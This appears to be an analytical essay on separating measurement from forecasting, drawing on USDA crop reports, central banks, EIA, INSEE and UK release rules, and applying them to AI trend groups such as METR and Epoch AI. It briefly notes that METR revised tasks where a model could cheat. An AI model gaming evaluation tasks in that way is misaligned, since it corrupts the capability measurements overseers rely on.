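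Lock-up takes a lot of work. In the 1990s some users wanted morning releases and suggested that staff finish the reports the day before and store them overnight. According to Allen, NASS and the Outlook Board refused to hold finished figures for that long. They agreed to morning releases but kept writing the reports in lock-up, and staff sometimes had to start before midnight.

### The price forecast that Congress banned

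In September 1927 the department's economists ended a report on cotton by warning that prices would probably fall over the next few months if "past relations between supply and price" held. Time magazine printed the warning and described a near-panic on the cotton exchanges.

Cotton prices fell after USDA forecast that they would. Congress believed the forecast had caused the fall, and so forbade USDA to publish cotton price forecasts, according to Townsend (1987) in *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*. The law dates from 1929, according to the Economic Research Service's *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market*. An attempt to repeal it failed in the late 1970s.

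After the ban, the cotton committee went on estimating prices every month but did not publish them, while USDA published price forecasts for many other products. Townsend compared the unpublished forecasts made before each crop year since 1964 with the futures market, where traders agree prices for later delivery. Both predicted the average price that farmers received about equally well. The officials may have done better by late summer, but Townsend judged that publishing their forecasts would have given traders little new information.

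That only weakly supports the fear that an official forecast would overwhelm the market, though it can't settle what happened in 1927. The ban also made it harder for outsiders to notice when the forecasters were wrong. The Economic Research Service later reported systematic errors in the cotton price models of USDA and other agencies, and the end of the ban in 2008 made reviewing them more urgent. The National Cotton Council announced in *Revision to US Cotton Table in USDA'S June 10 WASDE Report* (2008) that USDA planned to print its first cotton price forecasts in that June's outlook.

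In the 1927 dispute, Congress worried that the forecast would change the outcome, not that officials would bend their measurements to suit it. In AI, similarly, if investors believed a trusted measurer's forecast of rapid progress and paid for more computing power, they could help make the forecast come true. Separating measurement from forecasting wouldn't prevent this, because an outside forecaster can also move a market.

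### From mixed messages to one release

USDA created the Outlook Board because its forecasters had been too scattered. In 1972 agents working for the Soviet Union quietly bought much of the American grain crop at low prices. According to Allen, many people in the department knew of some of the purchases but had no system for combining what they knew. USDA began to pool its evidence in 1973 and set up the board in 1977. Before then, according to a trade account from Farm Journal, officials from different agencies had often confused traders by commenting separately on supply and demand.

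Publishing the outlook after the crop report created a new problem. Traders guessed how the board would interpret the new crop figures, and even USDA's top economists joined in. In January 1984 some users felt they had received conflicting signals from a crop report, two outlooks and a grain stocks report within about two weeks. From January 1985 NASS and the board published the crop report and the outlook together. NASS had to start work two or three hours earlier, and the board had to prepare likely scenarios beforehand because it had less time with the final numbers. USDA had improved its forecasting by having the forecasters work more closely with the statisticians.

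### Staff losses and a bad file

NASS lost 37% of its staff between September 2024 and December 2025, the largest share of any USDA agency, according to KBIA's *USDA lost 24,000 workers under Trump, hurting critical resources for farmers* (2026). A government shutdown also prevented it from publishing the October 2025 crop report. The Fence Post's *NASS* (2025) reported that the following month's outlook lacked some of its usual data.

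In October 2026 USDA corrected its September corn figures, raising the estimated yield by about 3% in Nebraska and lowering it by about 2% in Kansas. Lance Honig, who chairs the Agricultural Statistics Board, told Reuters that a computer file had wrongly combined data on irrigated and non-irrigated fields (*USDA to launch AI tool to check crop production data after errors*). He said USDA "should have caught" the error with proper validation.

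Growers were furious about the error. *Ohio Corn & Wheat demands transparency after costly USDA data error* (Ohio's Country Journal, 2026) links it to a fall in corn prices after the 9 October report, which forecast a yield of 181.2 bushels an acre. That part of the complaint doesn't follow, because NASS says the mistake was in the September data and correcting it left the October forecast unchanged. The mistake had also made Nebraska's crop look smaller, at 177 bushels an acre instead of 182, which should have supported prices. In November USDA cut its national production estimate to 15.893 billion bushels, and futures rose by as much as 3.7%, according to Bloomberg's *Corn Soars After USDA Cuts American Yield in Another Surprise*. The cut may simply reflect better information later in the harvest, but whatever the reason for it, farmers who had sold in October had lost money.

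Scott Hutchins, a USDA under secretary, denied that staff losses had caused the September error, and no published evidence settles the question. Lock-up didn't help, because it keeps figures secret whether or not they are correct. The statistics board's second review is supposed to catch data-entry mistakes, but this one got through. The Outlook Board takes its production figures from NASS, so the two units did not calculate the harvest independently.

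USDA planned to use a new AI tool to look for anomalies in November's data. It is also changing how it collects the data, with plans for simpler questionnaires and more satellite information (Clayton, 2026, *Turning to Technology, USDA Leaders Want Fewer Surprises in Acreage, Yield Estimates*). The department's leaders announced these changes, so although career statisticians control each month's estimate, they are not the only people who influence its method.

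USDA is also relocating staff. According to its *National Agricultural Statistics Service Reorganization*, St Louis will become the main centre for operations, but the Agricultural Statistics Board will stay in Washington. A second USDA fact sheet says the department's economists are moving to Kansas City, while work connected with the Outlook Board stays in Washington. These moves leave the firewall in place but may reduce the number of experienced staff. AgWeb's *USDA Expands Farmer Surveys to Improve Data Accuracy* reports that some data users fear both NASS and the board will lose expertise.

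### Central banks

The European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve Board all employ statisticians and forecasters. They differ in how many of the forecast figures they compile themselves.

| | ECB | Bank of England | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics it compiles | Money, credit and, with national central banks, the euro area's balance of payments | Money, lending and interest rates | Industrial production, credit and financial accounts |
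| Forecast | Staff projections, four times a year | Forecasts that staff prepare for the Monetary Policy Committee | Staff forecast before each policy meeting |
| Who measures GDP | Eurostat, from national data | ONS | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| When the public sees the forecast | After the policy meeting | With the policy decision | About five years later |

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, controls the inflation figures used to test the ECB's forecasts, so the ECB's economists are in the same position as the OBR with GDP. When inflation in 2021 and 2022 rose much faster than they had expected, everyone could see the size of the error. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts are likewise tested against figures from the ONS. Both banks have more control over their figures on money and lending, which their forecasters use as evidence but are seldom judged against.

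Forecasters can have poorly organized data even when their institution has a good statistics department. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, criticized out-of-date software and data management in his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting.

The Federal Reserve Board keeps measurement and forecasting less separate. Its Division of Research and Statistics compiles industrial production, a monthly index of the output of factories, mines and utilities. It also forecasts the economy, including industrial production, for the committee that sets interest rates. Board staff choose the index's method, see its results before anyone else and later revise them. Some firms' output isn't known in time for the first estimate, so the staff use judgement, as they do in forecasting, to infer it from other evidence, such as hours worked.

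Someone in the division could in principle fill the gaps with figures that suited the latest forecast, perhaps without noticing. Outsiders cannot check at the time because of the long delay before publication, but researchers can later compare old forecasts with the vintages of data the staff had when making them. The forecast is also attributed to the staff rather than to the policymakers, who publish their own projections separately, so the staff have less reason to defend an old number in public.

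### The Energy Information Administration

Congress set up the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in 1977, after an energy crisis that many lawmakers blamed partly on poor federal data, according to Lawson, Holt and Ratner in *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*. It runs compulsory surveys of energy companies and publishes weekly, monthly and annual figures on supplies, as the American Statistical Association's *Energy Information Administration* describes. It also makes short-term forecasts each month and publishes decades-long projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*.

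The law that created the EIA protects its statistics and its forecasts in the same sentence. As EIA quotes it, the administrator doesn't need any other federal official's approval for the substance of "statistical or forecasting technical reports". The department also can't require approval for how the EIA collects or analyses information, though the Paperwork Reduction Act still gives the White House budget office a say over its questionnaires. In return, the EIA must undergo an annual professional audit. In 1976, Congress had given the EIA's predecessor much the same protection and required it to publish audits of both its statistics and its forecasts.

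EIA's statisticians have stronger formal protection from interference than USDA's crop statisticians, and EIA's forecasters have it too. But it only protects them from officials outside the agency. EIA says it follows the principle that a statistical agency must be free from "political and other undue external influence", which doesn't cover pressure from its own forecasters. One administrator, appointed by the president, is responsible for the survey results, the outlook and the comparison between them.

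The EIA makes that comparison in its retrospective reviews. It takes the main case from each past outlook and sets it beside what later happened, for such things as oil prices and electricity sales. For a projection $P$ and an outturn $A$, the percentage error is

$$100 \times \frac{|P-A|}{A}$$

The EIA averages these errors for each quantity and reports how often it projected too high. A forecaster who is 10% too high half the time and 10% too low the other half has the same average absolute error as one who is always 10% too high, but only the second has an obvious bias to correct.

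Critics have complained for years that the EIA's outlooks expected too little wind and solar power. The EIA published an examination of its record on them in 2016. Part of its defence is that the main case assumes current laws stay in force. If a tax credit for wind farms is due to expire, the projection assumes that it will, even if Congress has repeatedly extended it. That's a fair answer for a projection, but it makes the record hard to judge. A low figure could come from the policy assumption or from a poor estimate of how fast costs would fall, and only the second is a forecasting error. To tell which it was, someone would have to rerun the old model with the policies that actually took effect.

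The EIA too has lost many staff. In 2025 it dropped its plans for that year's *International Energy Outlook*.

### INSEE

France's national statistical office, INSEE, compiles the country's GDP and consumer price statistics. It also publishes forecasts of both under its own name, usually for the next few quarters. INSEE chooses the methods and sees the first results. The finance ministry, not INSEE, prepares the forecast behind the government's budget. Because INSEE's forecasts look only a few quarters ahead, they can soon be checked against new data, although INSEE produces that data too.

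INSEE is part of France's economy ministry. At a conference session in 2017, Andreas Georgiou, a former head of Greece's statistical office, argued that such arrangements are inherently unsafe. He said governments shouldn't control the office that produces evidence about their performance, so statistics should be an independent branch of the state. Jean-Luc Tavernier, INSEE's director general, replied that working inside the government had not led to interference, and that moving out would probably weaken the office. *Securing the independence of official statistics* summarizes the exchange and describes how Greek authorities prosecuted Georgiou after he followed the European rules and corrected the country's figures.

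Georgiou had more reason than most to distrust ministers, but the evidence for his general claim is thin. Gerry O'Hanlon, a former head of Ireland's statistical office, responded to the speakers in *Does the production of official statistics need to be a separate branch*. He pointed out that it is hard to test whether distance from government makes statistics more independent, because countries also differ in their laws, press and civil service. He cited a list of ten things that protect statistical integrity and thought only three of them concerned the office's formal status. The others included release dates fixed in advance and a free press.

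This doesn't directly answer whether INSEE should forecast GDP, but it suggests that moving forecasting to a separate office may achieve less than people expect. Some of the other protections would be much easier for a small AI group to adopt.

### Statistics Norway's dispute over its researchers

Statistics Norway compiles the national accounts and the consumer price index. Its research department builds models of the Norwegian economy, uses them to publish regular forecasts, and provides models that the Ministry of Finance uses. The researchers and statisticians work under the same director general.

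In 2017 the director general of Statistics Norway, Christine Meyer, planned to shrink the research department and move many of its researchers to the departments that produce statistics. Economists inside and outside the office objected that this would damage research and put important models at risk. The finance minister, Siv Jensen, said she had lost confidence in Meyer, who saw the minister's involvement as a threat to the office's independence. Meyer resigned that November.

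The ministry oversaw the office and also relied on its models, so an argument about where some economists should work became an argument about whether a minister could interfere. That was enough to cause a crisis, even without falsified numbers. Jensen could reasonably argue that she was protecting a national resource, and Meyer that the head of a statistical office must be able to organize her own staff. Statistics Norway has kept its research department and still forecasts the economy.

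An AI trend group could face a similar problem if one funder cared mainly about its forecasts. The head of the group might find it hard to move researchers from forecasting to measurement, even if measurement was badly understaffed.

### Is it better to do both jobs together?

One argument for having the same office measure and forecast is that forecasters can help check the data. They notice when a number makes no sense, because they have to explain why it differs from what they expected. If they work in the same office as the person who compiled the number, they can ask that person about it and perhaps look at the raw returns.

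This is plausible, but the record is mixed. Forecasters can also find faults from outside. The OBR spotted the problem with student loans without compiling the public accounts, and the Bank of England has complained publicly about the ONS's labour force survey. Outsiders could see these problems in the published figures or their definitions. But only people with access to the field data could easily have found an error in a file that mixes irrigated and non-irrigated fields. USDA's staff had that access and were still slow to find the error, and access isn't enough if nobody has time to check the data.

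The argument about scarce expertise is stronger. Somebody who knows how farmers fill in a form, or why a power station's reported output can be misleading, is useful to both statisticians and forecasters. Few people have that knowledge, and USDA's economic intelligence improved after 1972 when the department brought them together. A small AI group is even less able to staff two complete teams. If METR hired forecasters who knew nothing about its tasks, they would probably make worse forecasts of time horizons, or would keep asking the people who knew the tasks.

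Forecasting can also show what needs measuring. Once the Bureau of Statistics began publishing expected harvests in 1911 and 1912, anyone could see when it had been wrong, and improving the monthly data became one of its main concerns. In 1929 it replaced its "par" calculation with a direct statistical relationship between a crop's condition and its final yield. It might have made this change without publishing forecasts, but its public mistakes gave it more reason to make it soon.

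The risk that a forecaster will adjust a measurement to suit a forecast, however, is hard to observe. None of these histories contains a proven case of an office changing a figure to make its own forecast look better. Since some of these offices have done both jobs for a long time, that is some evidence that the risk is small. The evidence is weak, though, because most revisions have a plausible explanation and outsiders rarely know which other explanations the staff considered. Holmes's scheme, for example, was discovered only because his partner sent an angry telegram.

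USDA's lock-up offers a compromise. NASS finishes its number before the Outlook Board receives it, so the forecasters can use the measurement but can't negotiate over it. The two groups still share a building, and the forecasters can tell the statisticians afterwards that a figure looks wrong. But a forecaster who spots a real error on the morning of release may be too late to stop it. An AI group that copied the rule would need a way for forecasters to report such errors in time without also letting them argue about the forecast.

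## Finding where measurement and forecasting meet in an AI trend group

USDA can keep its forecasters out of the crop estimate because everyone involved knows where the estimate ends and the outlook begins. In an AI trend group, the same author may go from one to the other within a page, so a group that wants a firewall has to find the boundary first. No statistical code sets out how to do this for AI, but the way official bodies divide their work suggests a procedure:

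1. List the group's published claims and label each one a measurement, a projection or a forecast.
2. For each measurement that a forecast relies on, write down the choices behind it, from the selection of tasks to the fitted trend.
3. Next to each choice, name the person who makes it and anyone who has published a forecast that it could help or hurt.
4. Redo the forecast with reasonable alternatives to each choice, to see which ones change it most.

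It's better to label each claim as a measurement or a forecast than to label whole documents, because one document can contain both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimates models' capabilities and makes "simple forecasts" from those estimates.

Some claims are easy to label. METR's January 2026 estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes is a measurement. A doubling time is also a measurement if it describes only models that METR has already tested. The date when the trend would reach a working month is a projection.

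Other cases are harder to classify. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa calculates when AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development. His model takes the growth of computing power as given, as in a projection. But he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Because he commits to a view of what will happen, the paper belongs with the forecasts.

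### From METR's tasks to its trend

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could cheat. Those are good reasons, but METR acknowledges that it updated the set "without having a rigid selection criteria" and that the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend. In a note for METR on the measure's limitations, Kwa explains that METR's researchers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. So whoever picks the tasks has to guess how fast AI will improve.

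METR also has to decide how long each task takes a person. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Kwa says using the arithmetic mean of several people's times, instead of the geometric mean, would raise the averages by about 25%. Counting failed attempts would also increase the measured task lengths. He describes these as judgement calls, and thinks METR's were reasonable.

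METR recalculated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had older estimates. It left out some because they were no longer available or needed different software, and others because they had been so far behind the best models that they were unlikely to change the trend. That saves money, but it means METR uses its expectations about the trend to decide which models to include. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint, that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier.

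Even the software that connects a model to its tools can affect the result. METR replaced its own system with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the old tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes are small compared with the confidence intervals, although a task-by-task comparison suggested that o3's drop was more than chance.

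METR then fits a success curve for each model. Correcting one mistake at this step lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Finally, someone has to choose where the trend line starts, which affects the doubling time. METR gives 196.5 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

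In its January announcement, METR gives reasons for most of these choices but doesn't say who made the final decisions. An outsider can therefore list the choices but can't complete the third step of the procedure without METR's help.

### METR researchers who forecast

Kwa led the time-horizon project with Ben West, according to their colleague David Rein in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Kwa regards the slope of the long-run trend, and the projection that it will reach a working month in 2030, as the project's most important results, and he has written that he thinks the paper did well on them. So he helped design the measure, made a projection from it and judged the result. His 2032 forecast depends much less on the measure. He deliberately left time horizons out of the model behind it because he thinks they are too poorly defined to show how quickly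 growth is accelerating.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast depends directly on the measure, because she predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours and a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. She pointed out that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, which would somewhat change the mix of tasks.

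By March she was working at METR and thought her forecast was much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she guessed that AI agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She doubted that her colleagues on METR's capability evaluations team could make suitable tasks fast enough.

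METR already has some division of labour, as Cotra doesn't describe herself as part of the team that makes the tasks. But METR's current tasks can't show whether 24 hours or 100 hours was closer, because both are above the 16-hour limit. If METR publishes a figure that settles the question, that figure will depend on tasks her colleagues chose.

The same January post contains a forecast without this problem. Cotra predicted that the top ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, roughly extending its trend of 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI calculates that index, so her employer, METR, doesn't control it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the index moved to a new statistical model on 4 November, eight weeks before her deadline. That change could affect how her forecast scores.

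In August, Cotra scored ten of her other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. She had given AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics journal. AI systems had since solved more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could write up the work well enough. She called the result ambiguous but the prediction "beaten in spirit". She explained her reasoning, but she was still judging the outcome of her own prediction.

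METR separates some speculation from its main research. It publishes Kwa's forecast in *Notes*, a section for "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation", and Kwa says in a later note that others at METR disagree with him, so readers can see whose opinion they are getting. But the section also includes technical work on how METR calculates time horizons, so the label doesn't separate forecasts from measurement. It also doesn't affect who chooses the tasks.

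### Epoch AI's index and its outlook for 2030

Epoch AI does both measurement and forecasting. In *For press*, it describes itself as tracking what drives AI progress, measuring capabilities and forecasting AI's impact on the economy and society.

Epoch AI's rules for the ECI leave fairly little to judgement once it has chosen the benchmarks. Under its *Methodology*, a model enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. The calculation uses only scores, not release dates or computing power, so it has no built-in assumption that newer or larger models must be better. People still decide which benchmarks to include, when to change the method and where to start a trend line.

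The outlook in Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, examines what would happen if developers kept scaling up their models. That condition makes it a projection, and the full report, *AI in 2030*, is subtitled "Extrapolating current trends". In its *Impact report 2025*, however, Epoch AI says the obstacles to scaling that it examined are probably surmountable. Someone who accepts that judgement will read the projection as a forecast.

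The outlook extrapolates performance in four fields, including mathematics. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned it to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI therefore has a stake in both measuring mathematical ability and predicting it.

Epoch AI has also helped to score other people's forecasts. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, it and two other groups analysed predictions that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine learning research, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, so the median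 forecast may look more accurate than it was.

Like METR, Epoch AI labels some of its output as opinion. Its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, gives the authors' views, which Epoch AI doesn't necessarily endorse. Epoch AI published 40 issues of it in 2025, compared with 14 reports and papers, so the label covers much of its output.

Readers should also check where each figure comes from. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* states that its time horizons come directly from METR, so finding the same number on both sites doesn't confirm it.

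### Overlap and bias

These documents show that the same organizations, and sometimes the same people, both measure and forecast. None of the documents shows anyone changing a task, a score or a curve to support a forecast.

Witkin, a very harsh critic, accuses METR of poor methods and misleading publicity in *Against the METR graph*, but even he doesn't allege that it chose its methods to suit staff forecasts. He objects that METR found the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work. METR paid bonuses for speed, but he argues that most people had little chance of earning one. He also cites METR's finding that engineers working on their own code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

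Some of what METR's researchers have written makes deliberate bias seem less likely. Kwa says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and Cotra announced within two months that her own forecast looked wrong. Neither statement rules out a subtler bias, such as looking harder for mistakes when progress seems slow, so it makes sense to have rules before anyone has proved misconduct.

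### Which choices change the answer most

METR's January 2026 table shows how to carry out the fourth step. If $h$ is the latest horizon, $H$ the target and $T$ the doubling time, then

$$\text{days to target} = T \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. The target is a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is about 31 times as long. Reaching it takes 4.97 doublings.

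| Trend since | Doubling time in days | Days from 320 minutes to a working month | Days if the starting value is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 976 | 1,040 |
| 2023 | 131 | 651 | 693 |
| 2024 | 89 | 442 | 471 |

This is arithmetic on one table, not a forecast of when AI will reach a working month. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the projected date forward by 534 days. Cutting the starting value by 20% delays the date by only 29 days on the faster 2024 trend, or 63 days on the slower 2019 trend. To bring the 2019 trend's date forward by 534 days by changing the starting value alone, METR would have had to measure Claude Opus 4.5 at about 35 hours.

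METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Forecasts starting from those two values range from 337 to 523 days on the fast trend and from 743 to 1,156 days on the slow one. The ranges don't overlap, so the choice of trend window affects the forecast more than the uncertainty METR reports about the starting value.

This comparison slightly understates the effect of corrections, though, because they can change the line's slope as well as lower it. Suppose a correction cuts the newest model by 20% but leaves a model from two years earlier unchanged. The doubling time of a line through those two points would rise from 89 days to about 93, and the delay would be 48 days instead of 29.

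METR's January update had a much larger effect of this kind. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the old and new trends used slightly different sets of models. Together, Opus 4.5's higher starting value and the shorter doubling time move the forecast date for a horizon of one working month about 195 days earlier. The higher starting value accounts for only 24 of those days.

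So the choice of trend window needs more protection than small corrections of level, as do task changes that affect old and new models differently. This also makes one of Witkin's criticisms more serious. He suggests that experts might do long tasks much faster than the people METR timed, but short ones at about the same speed. If so, the true trend is slower than METR's. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham is similarly concerned that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, because it never timed people on most of the longer tasks.

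A group can protect its headline window with little work by choosing it before seeing the next results, giving its reasons, and always publishing the other windows beside it. METR already publishes several. Above all, a forecaster shouldn't be able to change the headline window afterwards. When Cotra made her January forecast, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes. In a year, that would grow to about 17 hours at the long-run rate and 49 hours at the rate since 2024. Her median of 24 hours would have looked bold against the long-run trend and cautious against the recent one.

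### Three degrees of separation

A group could make named people in one team responsible for measurement, create two units with separate heads, or leave forecasting to another organization. The comparison below draws on how the statistical offices work because nobody has tested the three arrangements against each other in AI.

| | Named roles in one team | Two units with separate heads | Two organizations |
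|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Some record-keeping for each release | A second manager and locked data | Two sets of managers, systems and funders |
| Loss of expertise | Very little | Forecasters have less say over tasks | Forecasters may not understand the tasks |
| Choosing a method to suit a forecast | Easier to trace | Harder to do | The forecaster can only argue in public |
| Seeing results early | Still possible | Locked data can stop it | Stops unless the measurer shares results |
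| Resolving one's own forecasts | Stops if a colleague without a forecast decides | Stops if the measurement unit decides | Stops |
| Pressure from funders or developers | Remains | Remains | Remains for the measurer |

Even complete separation doesn't protect the measurer from its own funders or guarantee that the two organizations are independent of each other. METR paid Epoch AI to build a software engineering benchmark in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

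In AI, two organizations already divide measurement and forecasting between them. METR measures a trend that the AI Futures Project uses to forecast when AI will automate coding and research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls that trend the best individual piece of evidence on coding. Neither organization can change the other's work, whether METR's tasks or the AI Futures Project's forecast.

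Kwa has criticized the project's model because changing one assumption, about how quickly the growth of time horizons will accelerate, can move a key date from 2028 to about 2050. He doubts that time horizons can show whether that assumption is right. In this case, a measurer publicly warned that a forecaster was inferring too much from the data, much as the ONS and the OBR could disagree openly over student loans. But METR also publishes its own forecasts, so the separation is only one-way.

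### Can a few dozen people split?

The obvious objection is that these groups are too small to separate measurement from forecasting. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. Two full research units would have about a dozen people each, and the best person to design a task might be in the forecasting unit. A group that size would also struggle to find two heads who understood the tasks.

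That is a good argument against two units, but not against named roles. Only a few decisions have a large effect on the trend, so a group could give three people the final say on them. One would approve tasks and human times, another would choose models and check the runs, and the third would control the curve and the trend window. While they held those roles, they would publish no forecasts that depended on the measure. METR's other 22 technical staff could forecast freely and could still advise on tasks, but only in writing.

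This wouldn't stop people from influencing each other informally, and the three would still have private opinions about how fast AI is progressing. But they would have no published forecast to defend, and the written advice would help a reviewer see who had argued for a change. The group would lose three people's forecasts, which could matter a lot if they were its best forecasters. Rotating the roles every year or two would reduce this loss.

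For most AI trend groups, naming roles and choosing the trend window in advance seem the best first steps. METR could go a little further by having its existing capability evaluations team make the final decisions on tasks. Such a rule would fit well in METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The summary of that policy on METR's website focuses on keeping assessments of companies accurate and impartial, and doesn't mention staff forecasts.

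### What a public body could take over

A public body could also address the size problem by doing some of the measuring. Governments already contribute to METR's work. The AI Security Institute helps fund METR and developed the software it now uses, and the European AI Office has a technical assistance contract with it. But METR still chooses its own tasks and publishes the trend, so neither public body is a statistical office for AI.

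A public body would probably be most useful for creating the tasks and timing people doing them. Kwa describes both as very expensive, and how they affect the results for old and new models helps determine the slope of the trend. A public body could recruit a broader sample than METR's contacts, time specialists as well as generalists, and let every group use the results. METR, Epoch AI and others could then run the models and publish competing forecasts without any of them controlling the human times.

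There are good reasons to hesitate about having a public body measure AI. Tasks quickly become too easy for new models, so if the body took two years to approve new tasks, its measurements would always be out of date. A government may also want to promote its AI industry or justify regulating it, so the body would need the same protection from ministers that official statisticians have. It would also need the freedom to pay technical staff well enough to keep them.

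Anyone proposing to run AI measurement like official statistics would therefore have to specify who approves the tasks, whether the same body may forecast, and whether developers must let it test their models. If developers can refuse, the body could protect the human times from forecasters, but it would still need developers' permission to test their newest models.

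## Rules for release dates and early access

Even if METR gave the final say on its tasks to people who publish no forecasts, some of its staff would still know each result before the public. Official statisticians have detailed rules for the period before release, meant to stop ministers from delaying bad news and traders from acting on a number before everyone else has it. The rules also make it harder for an official who sees a figure a day early to give newspapers a favourable account of it before any critic has read it.

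### What the UK Code requires

Producers that follow the UK Statistics Authority's Code publish a 12-month release calendar. Where possible, they announce the exact date and time four weeks ahead. The chief statistician has to agree to any change, and the producer must announce it promptly and give the reason. Statistics come out at 9.30am on a weekday unless the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation agrees to another time.

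Before release, only people who compile or check the figures, or need them for operational reasons, may see them. The producer keeps a list of those people. Nobody may hint in public at what the figures will show. Statisticians can advise ministers on how to use the figures, but ministers must publish their statements and interpretation separately from the release.

The list covers only figures that aren't final yet. Section 11 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* (2007) bars the Code from dealing with who may see final figures before publication. The Minister for the Cabinet Office makes those rules for most official statistics, and the devolved governments make them for their own, so the people most likely to want early access decide who gets it. In Scotland, a later amendment normally prevents ministers' rules from allowing any early access to GDP or retail sales figures,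 or more than one working day's early access to other economic statistics.

The US government focuses more on when officials may comment. *Prerelease access to official statistics is not consistent with professional ethics*, which calls for ending early access everywhere, describes a 1985 directive from the White House budget office. It bars executive branch staff from commenting publicly on the principal economic indicators until at least an hour after release. Some staff see the figures before release, but journalists and political opponents have at least an hour to read them before officials can comment publicly.

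A ban on comment doesn't stop anyone from leaking or trading, and it depends on self-control. At 7.21am one day in June 2018, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the unemployment numbers due at 8.30. He gave no figure, but traders could guess that he wouldn't have drawn attention to bad news. In April 2019 his administration proposed changing the one-hour rule.

### The argument over early access

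Governments usually defend early access on practical grounds. Until 2017, UK policy allowed it only if refusing would significantly impede ministers in responding or acting at the moment of release. Australia allows early access when a release is complex or when journalists are likely to ask a minister about it. Canada shows senior officials a few series less than 24 hours ahead, partly to keep money markets orderly. Canada's reason is the most convincing, since a central bank that is ready for a shocking number may be able to prevent a panic.

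The ethical case against early access starts from impartiality. If statistics belong to the public, no user should see them before the others, and a politician who gains from seeing them early is no better than a trader who does. The comparison is a bit strained, because a trader's profit comes directly at someone else's expense, but it is a reply to the claim that early access is harmless as long as nobody trades on it.

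*Prerelease access to official statistics is not consistent with professional ethics* also argues that governments rarely need the access, because they should already be able to see problems in tax receipts, benefit claims and other administrative data before the statisticians have finished. This argument is convincing for slow changes in the public finances, but less so for a sudden change in a survey figure.

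Early access also gives officials a chance to interfere. A 2005 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found racial disparities in how police treated drivers after stopping them. Political appointees who saw the draft news release told the bureau's head to delete references to the disparities. He refused, so the Justice Department posted the report online without a news release and later demoted him. A statistician who expects a superior to read the draft first might soften it without being told to.

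From 2008, ministers and officials in England could see final figures 24 hours before release. The government cut the number of people with early access that year, but the number later rose again. For the labour market figures, it went from 77 at the end of 2011 to 122 five years later. The Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own statistics in 2017. This didn't require a new law, because the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 allows ministers' rules to leave the decision to the body that produces the statistics. A few Bank of England officials could still see figures early if they were due out on the day of an interest rate decision, and other government departments kept 24-hour early access for the statistics they produced.

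### Price movements before a release

Economists can look for leaks in market prices. If nobody knows a number before its release, prices shouldn't consistently move beforehand in the direction the number would justify. Alexander Kurov, a finance professor, tested this for the Wall Street Journal on 172 UK economic releases between April 2011 and December 2016. Government bond futures moved in the right direction before about 102 of them (59.5%). By chance, they would have done so before 86 on average, and before at least 102 only about one time in a hundred.

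That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove a leak, because traders who forecast better than the analysts in the usual surveys would produce the same pattern. A comparison with Sweden, where officials get no early access, slightly strengthens the case for a leak. The Swedish krona did not appear to move ahead of official figures between January 2011 and March 2017, whereas the pound often moved sharply in the hour before a UK release. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that suspicious movements in UK markets had declined since the ONS ended early access. We would expect that decline if some of the people with early access had been leaking, although other things changed in those years too.

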